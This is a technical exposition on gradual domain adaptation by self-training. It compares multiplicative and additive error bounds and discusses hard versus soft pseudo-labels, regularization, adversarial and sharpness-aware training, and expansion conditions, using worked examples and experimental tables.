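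Several things have to go wrong at once in the doubling chain, which suggests why self-training does better in practice. One is that the source classifier is oddly bad. Its threshold sits as close to the main group of positives as the margin allows, although there are nine empty units between the negatives and the group at −1. A source sample of 2,000 labelled points would contain about 20 from that group, and a classifier trained on the sample would have put the threshold in the empty space. The theorem has to cover the bad classifier because it assumes nothing about the source model except its loss.

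The wrong labels also have to be concentrated in one place. If 10 percent of the pseudo-labels are wrong at random, and some classifier separates the true classes with the full margin, that classifier has a loss of 10 percent on the pseudo-labels. Any classifier with a true loss above zero does worse, so with unlimited data the student recovers completely, although the theorem guarantees only a loss of at most 20 percent. Real mistakes are rarely this random. A classifier that misreads one slanted seven will probably misread others like it, so real chains presumably fall between the two cases.

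Finally, the points have to move in a particular way. Most of the positives stay at 1 while a batch of just the right size moves straight toward the boundary, and each later batch is larger. Rotation turns all the images together, and there is no reason for it to move only the group that the current classifier is about to misclassify.

Saberi, Najafi and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, turn this dependence on the kind of movement into a condition. They study a different training method, which prepares each classifier for the worst distribution that could come next, chosen from a family of possible distributions. For a given family, let g(η) be a loss that some classifier can always guarantee, whichever member of the family the data start from and whichever member within distance η comes next. The loss along the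 chain then obeys

e(t+1) ≤ g(2λ·e(t) + η)

Here η is the shift per step, and λ is the weight given to label changes in their measure of distance. If g is a straight line with slope k, the factor a in the error recursion is 2λk. The bound grows exponentially when 2λk is above 1 and levels off when it is below 1. Enlarging the family of distributions can raise g but never lower it, because the next distribution may then be a worse one. A family of all possible distributions includes those used in the doubling chain. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers a similarly wide range of cases, which helps to explain why its guarantee is so weak.

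Compounding errors remain a concern. The abstract of *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) gives the build-up of wrong pseudo-labels over many rounds, especially under large shifts, as the reason for a new method. One result on natural data also looks like multiplication. On Portraits, Kumar and colleagues ran a second, longer chain, with 20,000 intermediate photographs instead of 14,000, to reach later years. The error was about 2 percent on the source years, 16 percent after seven rounds, and 39 percent after ten rounds in the longer chain. A constant factor of 1.35 per round fits all three figures closely. But three figures are too few to establish a pattern, and the later photographs were hard for every method (self-training directly on them gave an error of 43.5 percent). The error would have risen in much the same way if the photographs simply changed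 faster in those years.

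## Why the student must be constrained and its labels hard

The one-step bound applies to a student that has a limited slope, learns from hard labels and minimizes a capped loss. Kumar and colleagues show that without the limit on the slope, or with soft labels, a student with the lowest possible loss can make exactly the same predictions as its teacher. Retraining then achieves nothing, however much unlabelled data there is. Without the cap on the loss, a few badly placed points can keep the boundary from moving, so retraining again achieves nothing.

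### How a student can copy its teacher

Suppose the slope has no limit. The teacher produced the pseudo-labels, so its predictions match all of them, and its only loss comes from points too close to its boundary. Multiplying its weights by a large enough number raises the magnitude of every score to at least 1 without changing any sign. The ramp loss is then zero, so no student can have a lower loss.

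In the example of the two moving intervals, the source classifier's score is M(x) = x. After the first shift the negatives end at −0.5, so the student 2x has zero loss and keeps its threshold at 0. At step 2 the negatives reach 0. If the closest point in the sample lies at −0.001, the student needs a slope of 1,000 for zero loss, which is possible for a model with no limit on its slope. At step 3 half of the negatives have crossed the threshold, and a steep student fits their wrong labels just as easily.

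A limit of R = 1 prevents this. After the first shift, the teacher has a loss of 6.25 percent on its own labels, because half of the negatives now lie inside its margin. Only a threshold of 0.5 reduces that loss to zero.

Soft labels allow copying even when the slope is limited. If the teacher gives a point a probability p of being positive and the student gives it q, the usual loss is

−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q)

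For any p, the loss is smallest when q = p. With p = 0.6, a student that also predicts 0.6 has a loss of 0.67, and a more confident one that predicts 0.9 has a loss of 0.98. The teacher matches its own probabilities at every point, so it is always a minimizer. In the interval example it is the only minimizer, because two different inputs are enough to fix a straight line.

The threshold after the first shift therefore depends on both the labels and the limit. The correct threshold is 0.5, halfway between the classes.

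| Labels | Slope of the student | Threshold after step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | At most 1 | 0.5 |
| Hard | No limit | Anywhere between −0.5 and 1.5, including 0 |
| Soft | At most 1 | 0 |
| Soft, computed from twice the teacher's score | At most 1 | 0.13 |
| Soft | Reduced to 0.5 by a penalty | −0.2 |

With hard labels and no limit on its slope, the student can move its threshold, but moving it does not lower the loss. With soft labels and a slope of at most 1, the threshold has to stay where it is. In either case, if the threshold stays at 0 along the whole chain, the student does no better than the unadapted source classifier and fails once the shifts add up to more than the margin.

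The last row shows that a student can differ from its teacher and still move the wrong way. The data have shifted right, so the teacher's soft labels give an average probability of a positive of 57.5 percent, although only half of the points are positive. A student with a flatter slope has to move its threshold left to reproduce that average. The hard labels are still half positive and half negative, because no point has crossed the threshold yet. After a small shift, the teacher's labels can therefore all be correct even though its confidence is out of date, and hardening the labels discards that confidence.

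### A few distant points can hold the boundary

The hinge loss has no upper bound, and Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which this makes gradual self-training fail in two steps. In their example, 99 percent of the data sit in two equal groups, with positives at (1, 1) and negatives at (−1, −1). The other 1 percent lie far away, with positives at (−0.5, 99) and negatives at (0.5, −99). The source classifier uses only the first coordinate, so it misclassifies only the distant 1 percent. Over two steps, the first coordinate of the main positive group moves from 1 to 1/3 to −1/3, the main negative group mirrors it, and the distant points stay where they are.

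At the first step, turning the boundary towards the second coordinate would reduce the loss on the main groups but increase it on the distant points, whose pseudo-labels are wrong. The turn changes the loss on each distant point 99 times as much as on an ordinary one, but distant points are 99 times rarer, so the two effects cancel exactly and the hinge student keeps the old boundary. At the next step the main groups cross that boundary and the error rises from 1 to 100 percent, although a classifier that used the second coordinate would have been right throughout.

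Under the ramp loss, the distant points can add no more than 1 percent to the total, however far away they are. The student therefore minimizes the total by removing a loss of about two thirds on the main groups, even though this adds loss on the distant points. It then classifies everything correctly at the next step, including the distant points.

The example drops the theorem's assumption of bounded data and needs extreme outliers. The smaller the share of wrongly labeled points, the further away those points must lie. Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 cannot be such outliers, though a network's internal features might be. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the hinge loss often gives better results than the ramp loss in practice, since it is far easier to minimize. For linear models it is convex, so an optimizer cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Their neural networks used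 cross-entropy, which is uncapped like the hinge loss, so their experiments tested the constraint and the hard labels but not the ramp loss.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Neural networks trained by gradient descent often behave as if they were constrained, even when they have more parameters than data points, so an explicit constraint such as regularization might have been unnecessary. Kumar and colleagues tested this by running gradual self-training without regularization. They then ran it with regularization but soft labels.

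For the two image datasets, regularization meant dropout, which randomly switches off half of a layer's outputs during training, and batch normalization, which rescales them using the average and spread of the current batch. On the synthetic Gaussian data it was a penalty on the weights. To compare the self-training steps fairly, they trained the source model without regularization in both the full and the unregularized version, and switched it on only for the later steps of the full one. Target accuracies in percent, with 90 percent confidence intervals, were:

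| | Gaussian | Rotating MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularization and hard labels | 99.3 ± 0.0 | 83.8 ± 2.5 | 82.6 ± 0.8 |
| Hard labels, no regularization | 84.6 ± 1.1 | 45.8 ± 2.5 | 76.5 ± 1.0 |
| Regularization, soft labels | 90.5 ± 1.9 | 44.1 ± 2.3 | 80.1 ± 1.8 |

On rotating MNIST, removing either regularization or hard labels lowers accuracy by nearly 40 points. The paper's introduction reports a slightly larger drop from removing regularization, from 88 to 46 percent, but the 88 comes from the main experiment, whose source model was regularized. Huang and colleagues' comparison uses the lower baseline from the ablation, which makes plain gradual self-training look about 4 points weaker than in the main experiment.

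The evidence for hard labels is much weaker on Portraits, where soft labels lower accuracy by only 2.5 points and the two confidence intervals just overlap. Removing regularization lowers accuracy by 6 points, leaving the chain about as accurate as an unadapted classifier, which scores 75.3 percent.

The weakened chains still did better on rotating MNIST than the unadapted classifier, which scored 31.9 percent, so they did not just copy their teachers. This is consistent with the theory for hard labels, because a copy of the teacher is only one of many students that fit its labels perfectly. For soft labels, dropout is a likely explanation, since a student that trains with half its features missing cannot reproduce its teacher exactly. Batch normalization may also help for a reason unrelated to margins, because rescaling by the current batch adapts the network a little to shifted images.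 The experiment therefore shows that these two techniques matter together, but not that they work by limiting the slope.

Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, reach a similar conclusion for data that do not shift. They prove that regularization and class separation matter to self-training with linear classifiers, and that without regularization, self-training may fail to find the features that distinguish the classes.

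### More data does not replace the constraint

In ordinary supervised learning, regularization matters most when data are scarce. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in a small sample, but it overfits less when given a large sample with true labels. An unregularized model therefore catches up with a regularized one as the data grow.

In self-training, more data only specify the teacher's labelling more precisely. A student that copies the teacher fits those labels perfectly, however many points there are. Kumar and colleagues therefore predicted that regularization would remain important at any sample size.

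They tested this with 2,000, 5,000 and 20,000 MNIST images. The source domain held the upright images, and each of the 20 later domains held the same images turned by another 3 degrees. Unlike in the standard version of rotating MNIST, the model did not have to recognize new digits, only the same digits at new angles. Accuracies at 60 degrees were:

| | 2,000 images | 5,000 images | 20,000 images |
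|---|---|---|---|
| Source classifier | 28.3 ± 1.4 | 29.9 ± 2.5 | 33.9 ± 2.6 |
| Gradual, no regularization | 55.7 ± 3.9 | 53.6 ± 4.0 | 55.1 ± 3.9 |
| Gradual, with regularization | 93.1 ± 0.8 | 91.7 ± 2.4 | 87.4 ± 3.1 |

The gap goes from 37 to 38 to 32 points. It narrows a little at the end only because the regularized chain gets worse, which Kumar and colleagues do not explain. The unregularized chain does not improve with ten times as many images. This is good evidence for the prediction, although it comes from one dataset, and 20,000 images are far from the unlimited data the theory assumes.

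### Stronger constraints on the student

Adversarial training constrains a classifier by moving each training point, within a small radius ε, to wherever the loss is highest and requiring the classifier to label it correctly there. It is usually used to protect models against deliberately altered inputs, and it often lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. Shi and Liu, in *Adversarial Self-Training Improves Robustness and Generalization for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023), used it with the pseudo-labels at each step of the gradual chain.

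This means the student can no longer just scale up the teacher. In a linear model with weights w, the worst move lowers a point's y·M(x) by ε‖w‖. Larger weights increase both the score and that reduction, so they cannot help with any point within ε of the boundary, and the student has to move the boundary away from those points. In the interval example, a radius slightly above 0.5 would keep every label correct even with no limit on the slope.

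Shi and Liu show the benefit in a simple case. Two Gaussian clouds of equal size lie on a line, centred at −μ and μ, so the best threshold is 0. The teacher's threshold has drifted to 0.3. A student that minimizes ordinary classification error on the teacher's hard labels returns exactly 0.3, even with unlimited data. An adversarially trained student with ε = 0.1 also counts every point within 0.1 of its threshold as an error. It reduces those errors by moving its threshold toward the sparse region between the clouds. It stops at 0.2 because moving more than 0.1 would start to contradict the teacher's labels outright. If the clouds don't move, two more rounds bring the threshold to 0. The threshold improves only if the clouds are far enough apart to leave a sparse region between them.

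On rotating MNIST, Shi and Liu's ordinary gradual chain reached 90.1 percent accuracy on unaltered target images but only 6.0 percent on images altered to fool it. A chain with adversarial training throughout reached 90.6 and 83.5 percent. A chain that used ordinary training for the first eight adaptation steps and adversarial training after that reached 96.7 and 88.9 percent. A version that discarded fewer doubtful examples reached 97.2 percent on unaltered images, close to the 98.4 percent of a chain that received true labels at every step.

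The best starting point fits Shi and Liu's explanation. They compared the two kinds of training on the same pseudo-labels and found that adversarial training gave better accuracy except in the first two domains, where nearly all the labels were correct. However, they chose the starting point using labeled validation data from the target domain, which a real user would not have. Without that choice, the gain on unaltered images was 0.5 points on rotating MNIST and 2.7 on Portraits. The large gain in robustness to altered images does not depend on that choice.

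Sharpness-aware minimization applies the same idea to the weights. It looks for a model whose loss stays low even after the most harmful small change to its weights. Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared it with Adam, a standard optimizer, on the usual four gradual datasets. The gain averaged 0.82 points and ranged from 0.53 on colour-shift MNIST to 1.03 on Cover Type. On the three image datasets, the gain was smaller than the margin of error around Adam's result.

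The ordinary version already had dropout, batch normalization and a penalty on the weights, so this comparison measures the effect of one more constraint, which was small. The method gained 4.76 points on average when Schapiro and Zhao applied the source classifier directly to the target, without self-training. Several variants that need less computation did worse than Adam in the gradual chain, and with one of them accuracy on rotating MNIST fell from 93.8 to 85.1 percent. Schapiro and Zhao's theoretical bound for the method is also no better, as the amount of data grows, than the existing bound for ordinary gradual self-training.

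Later work has varied other parts of the procedure. Saberi and colleagues, who train against the worst distribution that could come next, allow for a larger shift when the previous step's worst-case loss was high. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, keep the hard labels, dropout and batch normalization. Their model relabels the data after every small batch instead of labelling a whole domain at once, as the original method does. It also trains on two neighbouring domains together, gradually shifting the weight from the old one to the new. They report gains of 0.9 to 11.2 points over the second-best method on the four datasets. Their comparison covers five gradual methods but not adversarial self-training, so it is unclear which approach is better.

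### A reason to differ, and its price

A student improves on its teacher only if something in its training makes the teacher's own answer less than optimal. With a limited slope and hard labels, the unlabelled loss U, which is the teacher's ramp loss on its own labels, measures how strongly training pushes the student away from the teacher's answer. But U is also the most that one round of retraining can add to the true loss, so the same push that moves the boundary along with the data can also spread the teacher's mistakes.

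If the data do not shift, hard labels can make the student worse than its teacher. In the earlier example with groups of positives at 0 and 1, training on hard labels raised the loss from about 1 percent to 1.9 percent. A student trained on soft labels would have copied its teacher and stayed at about 1 percent. Hardening turned the teacher's low-confidence guess about the points at 0 into a full-confidence label, and fitting that label made the student less accurate on the points at 1.

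Copying the teacher also has a drawback once the data shift. In the chain whose error keeps doubling, soft labels would also leave the threshold at 0, so the error would grow in exactly the same way. In the example with two moving intervals, soft labels lead to an error of 50 percent and hard labels to none. Using hard labels therefore relies on most of the teacher's labels still being right, which is more likely when the shift is gradual.

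Even so, soft labels can work if something else makes the student change. Takahashi (2022), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, studied repeated self-training on two fixed Gaussian clouds, with a fresh unlabelled batch each round. The analysis uses a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous but usually agrees with simulations. With only a few rounds, fairly hard labels and large updates work best. Over many rounds, soft labels with a weak penalty on the weights do well, because many small updates extract information from the data with almost no noise. When one class is much rarer, Takahashi proposes starting with soft labels and gradually hardening them.

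So labels need not always be hard, but soft-label training takes time that a gradual chain may not have. Takahashi's clouds stay fixed while the classifier improves. In the interval example, the boundary has to move by 0.5 at every step, and a student whose threshold moves less than that falls further behind each time until points cross it. Several rounds of soft-label training within each domain might close that gap, but Takahashi did not study shifting data.

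Hard labels can help even when some of them are wrong. In *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) repeatedly retrained a linear classifier on the same data, starting with a random share of the labels wrong. Most of the improvement came from hard pseudo-labels, which corrected many of the wrong labels. Soft labels sometimes did better, especially with little data or little noise, but the gains were often similar. These results assume settings tuned to minimize the true error, which nobody can measure without labels. Too many rounds also made the classifier worse, so Takanami and colleagues recommend stopping early. A gradual chain cannot simply stop early, because it still has to reach the target.

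## When each step only adds to the error

Two years after the multiplicative bound, Wang and colleagues proved one in which the number of steps no longer appears in an exponent. It limits the target loss to

source loss + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

O(·) hides constant factors, and Õ(·) also hides logarithmic factors. TΔ is the total distance the data shift, T/√n is the sampling error from T rounds of retraining, and the last term shrinks as the total number of unlabelled examples grows. He et al. later restated the theorem with essentially the same proofs. Both papers describe the change from exponential to linear growth in T as an exponential improvement.

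The theorem also assumes less. The loss can be any function with a limited slope, and the Wasserstein distance can be of any order. A step may be larger than the margin, and class proportions may change. The theorem also doesn't assume that a good classifier exists for the target domain, which is surprising for a result about successful adaptation. The reason it doesn't need this assumption is in the proof.

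### One classifier on two domains

The first part of the argument, Lemma 1, involves no training. It bounds how much the average loss of a fixed classifier M can differ between two domains, given that M has a slope of at most R and the loss has a slope of at most ρ.

Pair each labelled point (x, y) of the first domain with a point (x′, y′) of the second. The classifier's score differs by at most R‖x − x′‖ between them, so the loss differs by at most

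ρ(R‖x − x′‖ + |y − y′|) ≤ ρ√(R² + 1) · √(‖x − x′‖² + |y − y′|²)

The last square root is the distance between the two labelled points. Averaging over all pairs, and choosing the pairing with the smallest average distance, gives

|L_P(M) − L_Q(M)| ≤ c·W₁(P, Q) ≤ c·W_p(P, Q), where c = ρ√(R² + 1)

The distance here covers inputs and labels together, so changing a label from −1 to 1 counts as a move of 2 units. This is how the theorem allows for changing class proportions. It also means nobody can calculate Δ from unlabelled data alone. He and colleagues acknowledge this, and avoid the problem by assuming a feature space in which the same features always give the same label probabilities.

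If every point keeps its label as it moves, the label term disappears and c is ρR. For the ramp loss, ρ is 1, so with R = 1, a shift that moves points by 0.1 on average can change the loss by at most 10 percentage points.

### From teacher to student

Proposition 1 compares the teacher on its own domain with the student on the next one. Its proof has four steps:

1. The student's loss on the new domain is close to its loss on the n sampled points, measured against their true labels. The difference is of order 1/√n.
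2. On those points, the student gives the same output as the teacher, so the two have the same loss.
3. The teacher's loss on the sample is close to its loss on the whole new domain, again to within order 1/√n.
4. By Lemma 1, the teacher's loss on the new domain is at most its loss on the old one plus cΔ.

Writing s′ for the sampling error of one round, the result is

Lₜ₊₁(Mₜ₊₁) ≤ Lₜ(Mₜ) + cΔ + s′

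In this case, the error recursion has a = 1. The teacher's loss passes to the student unchanged, and each step adds a fixed amount. After T steps, the loss is at most L₀(M₀) + cTΔ + Ts′, which contains every term of the theorem except the last.

### Where the last term comes from

Wang and colleagues were not satisfied with this simple version. Even if the total distance TΔ stays constant, the sampling term grows with T, so fewer steps always give a better bound. But in experiments, a moderately large number of steps had worked best.

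They therefore turned to online learning, which studies models that learn from data arriving in sequence. A theorem by Kuznetsov and Mohri limits a model's loss on the last domain in a sequence to its average loss over the whole sequence, plus a discrepancy term and some terms that shrink as the sequence gets longer. The discrepancy is the largest amount by which any classifier in the family can do worse on the last domain than on average across all the domains. When all domains have equal weight, Lemma 1 limits the discrepancy to about cTΔ/2, because the domains are on average half the path's length from the last one.

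If each domain counts as one item in the sequence, the shrinking terms are of order 1/√T, so they would remain even with unlimited data in every domain. Wang and colleagues avoid this by counting each example as an item instead. They imagine the model collecting n examples in a buffer, retraining when the buffer is full, and then emptying it. The procedure is the same, but the sequence now has nT items, so the terms are of order 1/√(nT).

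Kuznetsov and Mohri's theorem requires the final model's average loss over all the domains. To bound that average, the proof first applies Proposition 1 T times to bound the final model's loss on the target, then uses Lemma 1 to carry the result back to the earlier domains. But the loss on the target is what the theorem is supposed to bound. The proof already has the simple bound before the online-learning argument starts, and that argument only adds positive terms to it.

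The 1/√(nT) term therefore weakens the bound slightly, and it cannot explain why more steps help in practice. This matters for the paper's advice on the best number of steps, because that advice depends on a tradeoff between this term and the others.

The hidden logarithms can also be large. For rotating MNIST with 21 rounds of 2,000 images, T/√n is 0.47 and 1/√(nT) is only 0.005. But for a network with L layers, the full theorem includes the term

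√((ln nT)^(3L−2)/(nT))

With three layers, as in the paper's experiments, this comes to about 19 before any constants, while the ramp loss can never exceed 1.

### The same guarantee without self-training

Lemma 1 holds for any classifier in the family, including the source classifier. Applying it to M₀ at each step along the path gives

L_T(M₀) ≤ L₀(M₀) + cTΔ

This is the bound for the unadapted source classifier. It has the same first two terms as the bound for gradual self-training, without the sampling terms. It can be even smaller, because Lemma 1 also applies directly to the source and target, and He and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most TΔ. The additive bound therefore gives no reason to prefer gradual self-training to using the source classifier unchanged.

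This conclusion is an inference from the paper's lemma. Wang and colleagues do not draw it, and nobody else seems to have published the comparison or an answer to it.

Both limits are upper limits, so the adapted classifier may still be far better than its bound, and the experiments show this. Wang and colleagues plot the unadapted classifier as a baseline for each of their four datasets. But the bound can never prove that the adapted classifier is better than the unadapted one. Its right-hand side is also a valid limit for the unadapted classifier, so it can't be lower than that classifier's actual loss. On Portraits, the unadapted classifier was wrong on 24.7 percent of target pictures in Kumar and colleagues' experiment. For the ramp loss, the right-hand side must therefore be at least 24.7 percent, whatever the distances are, even though gradual self-training reduced the error to 16.2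 percent.

In the example of the two moving intervals, R is 1 and every point moves 0.5 per step, so the additive bound allows a loss of 50 percent after one step, 100 percent after two and 250 percent after five. The unadapted classifier makes its first mistakes at step 3, so the bound is already uninformative by the time adaptation is needed. The multiplicative bound starts from zero loss here and stays at zero for all five steps.

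Path length is still a popular guide. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) identifies the shift accumulated along the chain as an important factor in gradual self-training. A short path is a good sign for self-training, but it is just as good a sign for a classifier that is never updated.

### Why the proof needs a student that copies

The second step in the proof of Proposition 1 explains why the two guarantees look so alike. The appendix justifies that step on the grounds that the student's output equals the teacher's on every sampled point. In the paper's formula for self-training, the pseudo-label is the teacher's score, a kind of soft label. The teacher belongs to the family of models, so some student can always reproduce those scores exactly. If the loss is smallest only when the outputs match, as with squared error, the trained student must match the teacher on every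 sampled point.

The proof therefore covers a student that copies its teacher. Such a student does not adapt, as the previous section showed, so the same bound applies to the source classifier.

Using hard labels is a large change for this proof, though Wang and colleagues describe it as a small modification to the loss. A student trained on the sign of the teacher's score isn't trained to reproduce the score itself, so the second step no longer follows. Counting mistakes instead of measuring a loss with limited slope doesn't fix the proof. The student and teacher might then agree on every sampled point, but Lemma 1 would fail, because a tiny move across the boundary can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

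Two earlier examples show that the proposition is false for hard labels. With unlimited data and no shift, the proposition implies that the student has exactly its teacher's loss. In the example with small groups of positives at 0 and 1, the loss rises from about 1 percent to 1.9 percent. In the interval example after the first shift, the source classifier has a loss of 6.25 percent on the new data, and retraining on that same data reduces the loss to zero.

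The paper's experiments used Kumar and colleagues' code, whose standard procedure trains on hard labels, so they are evidence about a method the proof does not cover.

### What hard labels add

Shi and Liu come closest to making this criticism in print. They point out that Wang and colleagues assume the new model can always fit the pseudo-labels without error, but in experiments the training error is small and never zero.

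For the ramp loss, the earlier point-by-point argument about retraining without a shift shows what happens without that assumption. If g is the student's loss on the hard pseudo-labels, then with unlimited data from a single domain,

L(student) ≤ L(teacher) + g

In the example with the groups at 0 and 1, g is 0.9 percent, which is exactly how much the loss rises. If g is zero, the student is no worse than its teacher, and the additive recursion still holds even with hard labels. Otherwise each step adds g as well as RΔ (for points that keep their labels). g is the training loss, so anyone can measure it, and it is never more than the teacher's unlabelled loss U on the same data.

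Shi and Liu prove a more general additive bound, which covers more than two classes and also adversarial training. With the adversarial radius set to zero, it applies to ordinary self-training on hard labels. Each step adds four things to the loss:

- the smallest loss that any student can reach on the pseudo-labels, which is g again
- the smallest combined loss that any single classifier has on the old and new domains
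- a discrepancy, which is the most by which any classifier's margin loss against the teacher's labels can rise between the two domains
- a sampling error

This bound drops the doubtful assumption but still gives no useful guarantee for the interval example. Although g is zero there, the discrepancy is at least 22 percentage points per step, which adds up to more than 100 percent over the five steps.

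### How an additive bound allows exponential growth

The chain whose error keeps doubling is consistent with a bound that grows only linearly, because the two theories measure the shift differently. In that chain, the longest move per step stays below the margin, but the batches keep doubling in size, so the order-1 distance grows along with the error.

By step 10, the first four batches, which make up 7.5 percent of the data, have each moved 2 units, from 1 to −1. The fifth batch, another 8 percent, has moved 1.1 units, so the total path length is 0.238. Adding the starting loss of 1 percent gives an additive bound of 24.8 percent, while the actual error is 16.5 percent. The threshold never moves in this chain, so Lemma 1 alone proves the bound, even though the labels are hard.

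So the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps even when it grows only in proportion to the distance travelled. The claim of an exponential improvement assumes that Δ stays constant as T increases, which rules out this kind of chain. The improvement is real under that assumption. For example, suppose a chain starts with a loss of 1 percent and moves every point by 0.01 in each of ten steps, with R = 1 and unlimited data. The multiplicative bound is above 1,000 percent, and the additive bound is 11 percent.

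### Where each bound is informative

The table compares the two bounds on three examples from earlier sections, all with unlimited data and R = 1. The additive bound uses the order-1 distance, which makes that bound as small as possible.

| | Additive bound | Multiplicative bound | Actual error without adaptation | Actual error with gradual self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moving intervals, 5 steps | 250% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
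| Two-step counterexample | 133% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Doubling chain, 10 steps | 24.8% | Over 100% | 16.5% | 16.5% |

The additive bound is informative when the average point moves much less than one margin, 1/R, over the whole path. Within that range, it still applies even if the starting model is imperfect, the classes overlap and the class proportions change. It is best read as a limit on the harm from retraining. If the student reproduces its teacher's soft labels, or fits the hard ones almost perfectly, many rounds of retraining cannot add much error beyond what the shift itself causes.

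The guarantee also needs far less data when errors only add. In the earlier example with five steps and a target loss of at most 10 percent, the multiplicative bound required about 600 million unlabelled examples per step. If each step instead adds two sampling errors of the same form, about 530,000 are enough. But the guarantee for the unadapted classifier needs no unlabelled examples.

The multiplicative bound is informative only under the stricter conditions described earlier. Above all, the source classifier must be nearly perfect, each step must be smaller than its margin, and the chain must be short unless the starting loss and the sampling error are both exactly zero. But the total shift can be as large as we like. Of the two bounds, only this one can guarantee that gradual self-training succeeds where the source classifier fails.

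Real chains often fall outside both ranges. On Portraits, the source classifier has an error of about 2 percent and goes through seven rounds of self-training. The multiplicative bound is then at least 256 percent, even ignoring the shift and the sampling error, and the additive bound is at least 24.7 percent. A newer analysis, *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, separates the error in the labels the model keeps from the penalty for rejecting the others, and in its bound both accumulate only logarithmically. This slower growth requires conditions on the data and on the model's confidence that neither older bound uses.

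## When the data let a chain correct its own errors

A chain corrects itself when the factor a in the error recursion is below 1, so each step passes on only part of the error it inherits. Small steps alone cannot ensure this, because the chain whose error keeps doubling also takes small steps. Ensuring it requires further assumptions about the data, and sometimes a different kind of student.

### Two round clouds

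The cleanest case of self-correction comes from Kumar and colleagues. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud, with the positives centred at μ and the negatives at −μ. The spread σ is the same in every direction, though it may change from step to step. The best linear classifier has weights of length 1 that point straight at the positive centre, w* = μ/‖μ‖. The theorem has four conditions:

- The source classifier's weights lie within 1/4 of the best ones. For weights of length 1, that is an angle of about 14 degrees.
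- The centre μ moves by at most B/4 per step and always stays at least B from the midpoint between the classes.
- The unlabelled data are unlimited.
- Each student has the lowest unlabelled loss U of all weights that have length at most 1 and lie within 1/2 of its teacher's weights.

Every student is then the best possible classifier for its own domain, however long the chain.

A shift of B/4 can turn the best direction by at most 1/4. If the teacher was already off by 1/4, the new best weights are at most 1/2 away from the teacher's, which is the limit of the student's search. No inherited error remains after the first step, so later steps only need to correct for the turn in the best direction caused by each new shift.

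If the class centres lie 2σ from the midpoint between them, the classes overlap, and even the best classifier is wrong on 2.3 percent of points. A teacher that is already 14 degrees off is wrong on 4.0 percent after the data turn another 14 degrees away from it. Its student is wrong on only 2.3 percent, which matches the best classifier. In the recursion, a is therefore 0 and b is the error caused by the overlap between the classes.

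Minimising the unlabelled loss U, which is high when many points lie close to the boundary, can find the right direction because the clouds are round. For weights of length 1, the scores within each class have the same spread σ whichever way the weights point, so turning the weights changes only the distance between the two groups of scores. That distance is greatest, and U is lowest, when the weights point at a class centre.

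But U is equally low when the weights point at the negative centre, and that classifier gets nearly every label wrong. U depends only on the size of the scores, so it is the same for a classifier and its exact reverse. The student must therefore search only near its teacher. The teacher just has to steer the student to the correct one of the two classifiers, and a rough teacher can do that as well as a perfect one.

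The theorem assumes an ideal student that finds the lowest nearby value of U. Self-training never raises U, but it may not reach that value, and Kumar and colleagues leave that question open. The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the clouds are round. If the data spread more widely in some direction unrelated to the classes, weights in that direction also move points away from the boundary and lower U. Still, the conclusion can hold when these assumptions are not fully met. In Kumar and colleagues' synthetic test, gradual self-training was almost perfect even though the clouds were not round and each domain had only 500 unlabelled examples.

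### Wrong labels among right ones

Most data do not form two round clouds. A more general condition looks at which examples lie close to the mislabelled ones.

Suppose 100 examples of one class are arranged in a row, and the neighbours of each are the two nearest examples on either side. The teacher mislabels ten of them. The student's penalty is the number of pseudo-labels it contradicts plus the number of examples that have a neighbour with a different label.

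If the ten wrong labels are spread evenly along the row, the penalty for keeping them is 50, because each one puts itself and four neighbours in conflict. The penalty for correcting them is only 10, so the student corrects them all. If the ten form one block in the middle of the row, the penalty for keeping them is 8, because only the four examples around each end of the block are in conflict. The penalty for correcting them is still 10, so the student keeps the block, although the teacher's error rate is the same in both cases.

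*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a condition called expansion. Two inputs are neighbours if small changes to each, such as a crop or a slight change in pixel values, can produce the same input. The neighbourhood of a set is the set itself plus all its neighbours. A class has expansion factor κ if every small enough set of its examples has a neighbourhood with at least κ times the set's probability. In the row, the neighbourhood of the scattered errors is five times their size, but the neighbourhood of the block is only 1.4 times its size. The condition has to hold for every small set, so the row as a whole expands poorly.

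Their student also differs from the one in plain gradual self-training. It fits the teacher's hard labels but is penalised wherever it gives neighbours different labels. With this penalty and a large enough κ, the student must correct most of the teacher's errors. Suppose κ is 6, the teacher mislabels 10 percent of each class, no neighbours belong to different classes, and the student is perfectly consistent. Could the student keep 3 of the teacher's 10 percentage points of error?

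1. The neighbourhood of those mistakes covers at least 18 percent of the data. At most 10 percent can be the teacher's mistakes, so at least 8 percent are neighbours with correct pseudo-labels.
2. A consistent student that is wrong on the 3 percent is also wrong on these neighbours, so it contradicts at least 8 percent of the data where the teacher was right.
3. It also contradicts the 7 percent where it corrected the teacher, which makes at least 15 percent in all.
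4. The true labelling is just as consistent and contradicts only 10 percent. A student that minimizes its loss would therefore not keep those mistakes.

The same calculation rules out anything above 2 percent. The student can also make new mistakes on up to 2 percent of the data, so its total error is at most 4 percent, or 0.4 times the teacher's. The correct labels override the wrong ones because there are more of them, even though no one knows which labels are wrong.

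In the general theorem, ν is the share of examples so close to another class that a small change could carry them across. Then

student's error ≤ 2/(κ − 1) · teacher's error + 2κ/(κ − 1) · ν

The factor a is therefore 2/(κ − 1), which is below 1 only if κ is above 3. The teacher must also mislabel less than 1/κ of each class, so the chain cannot correct a class with more than a third of its labels wrong.

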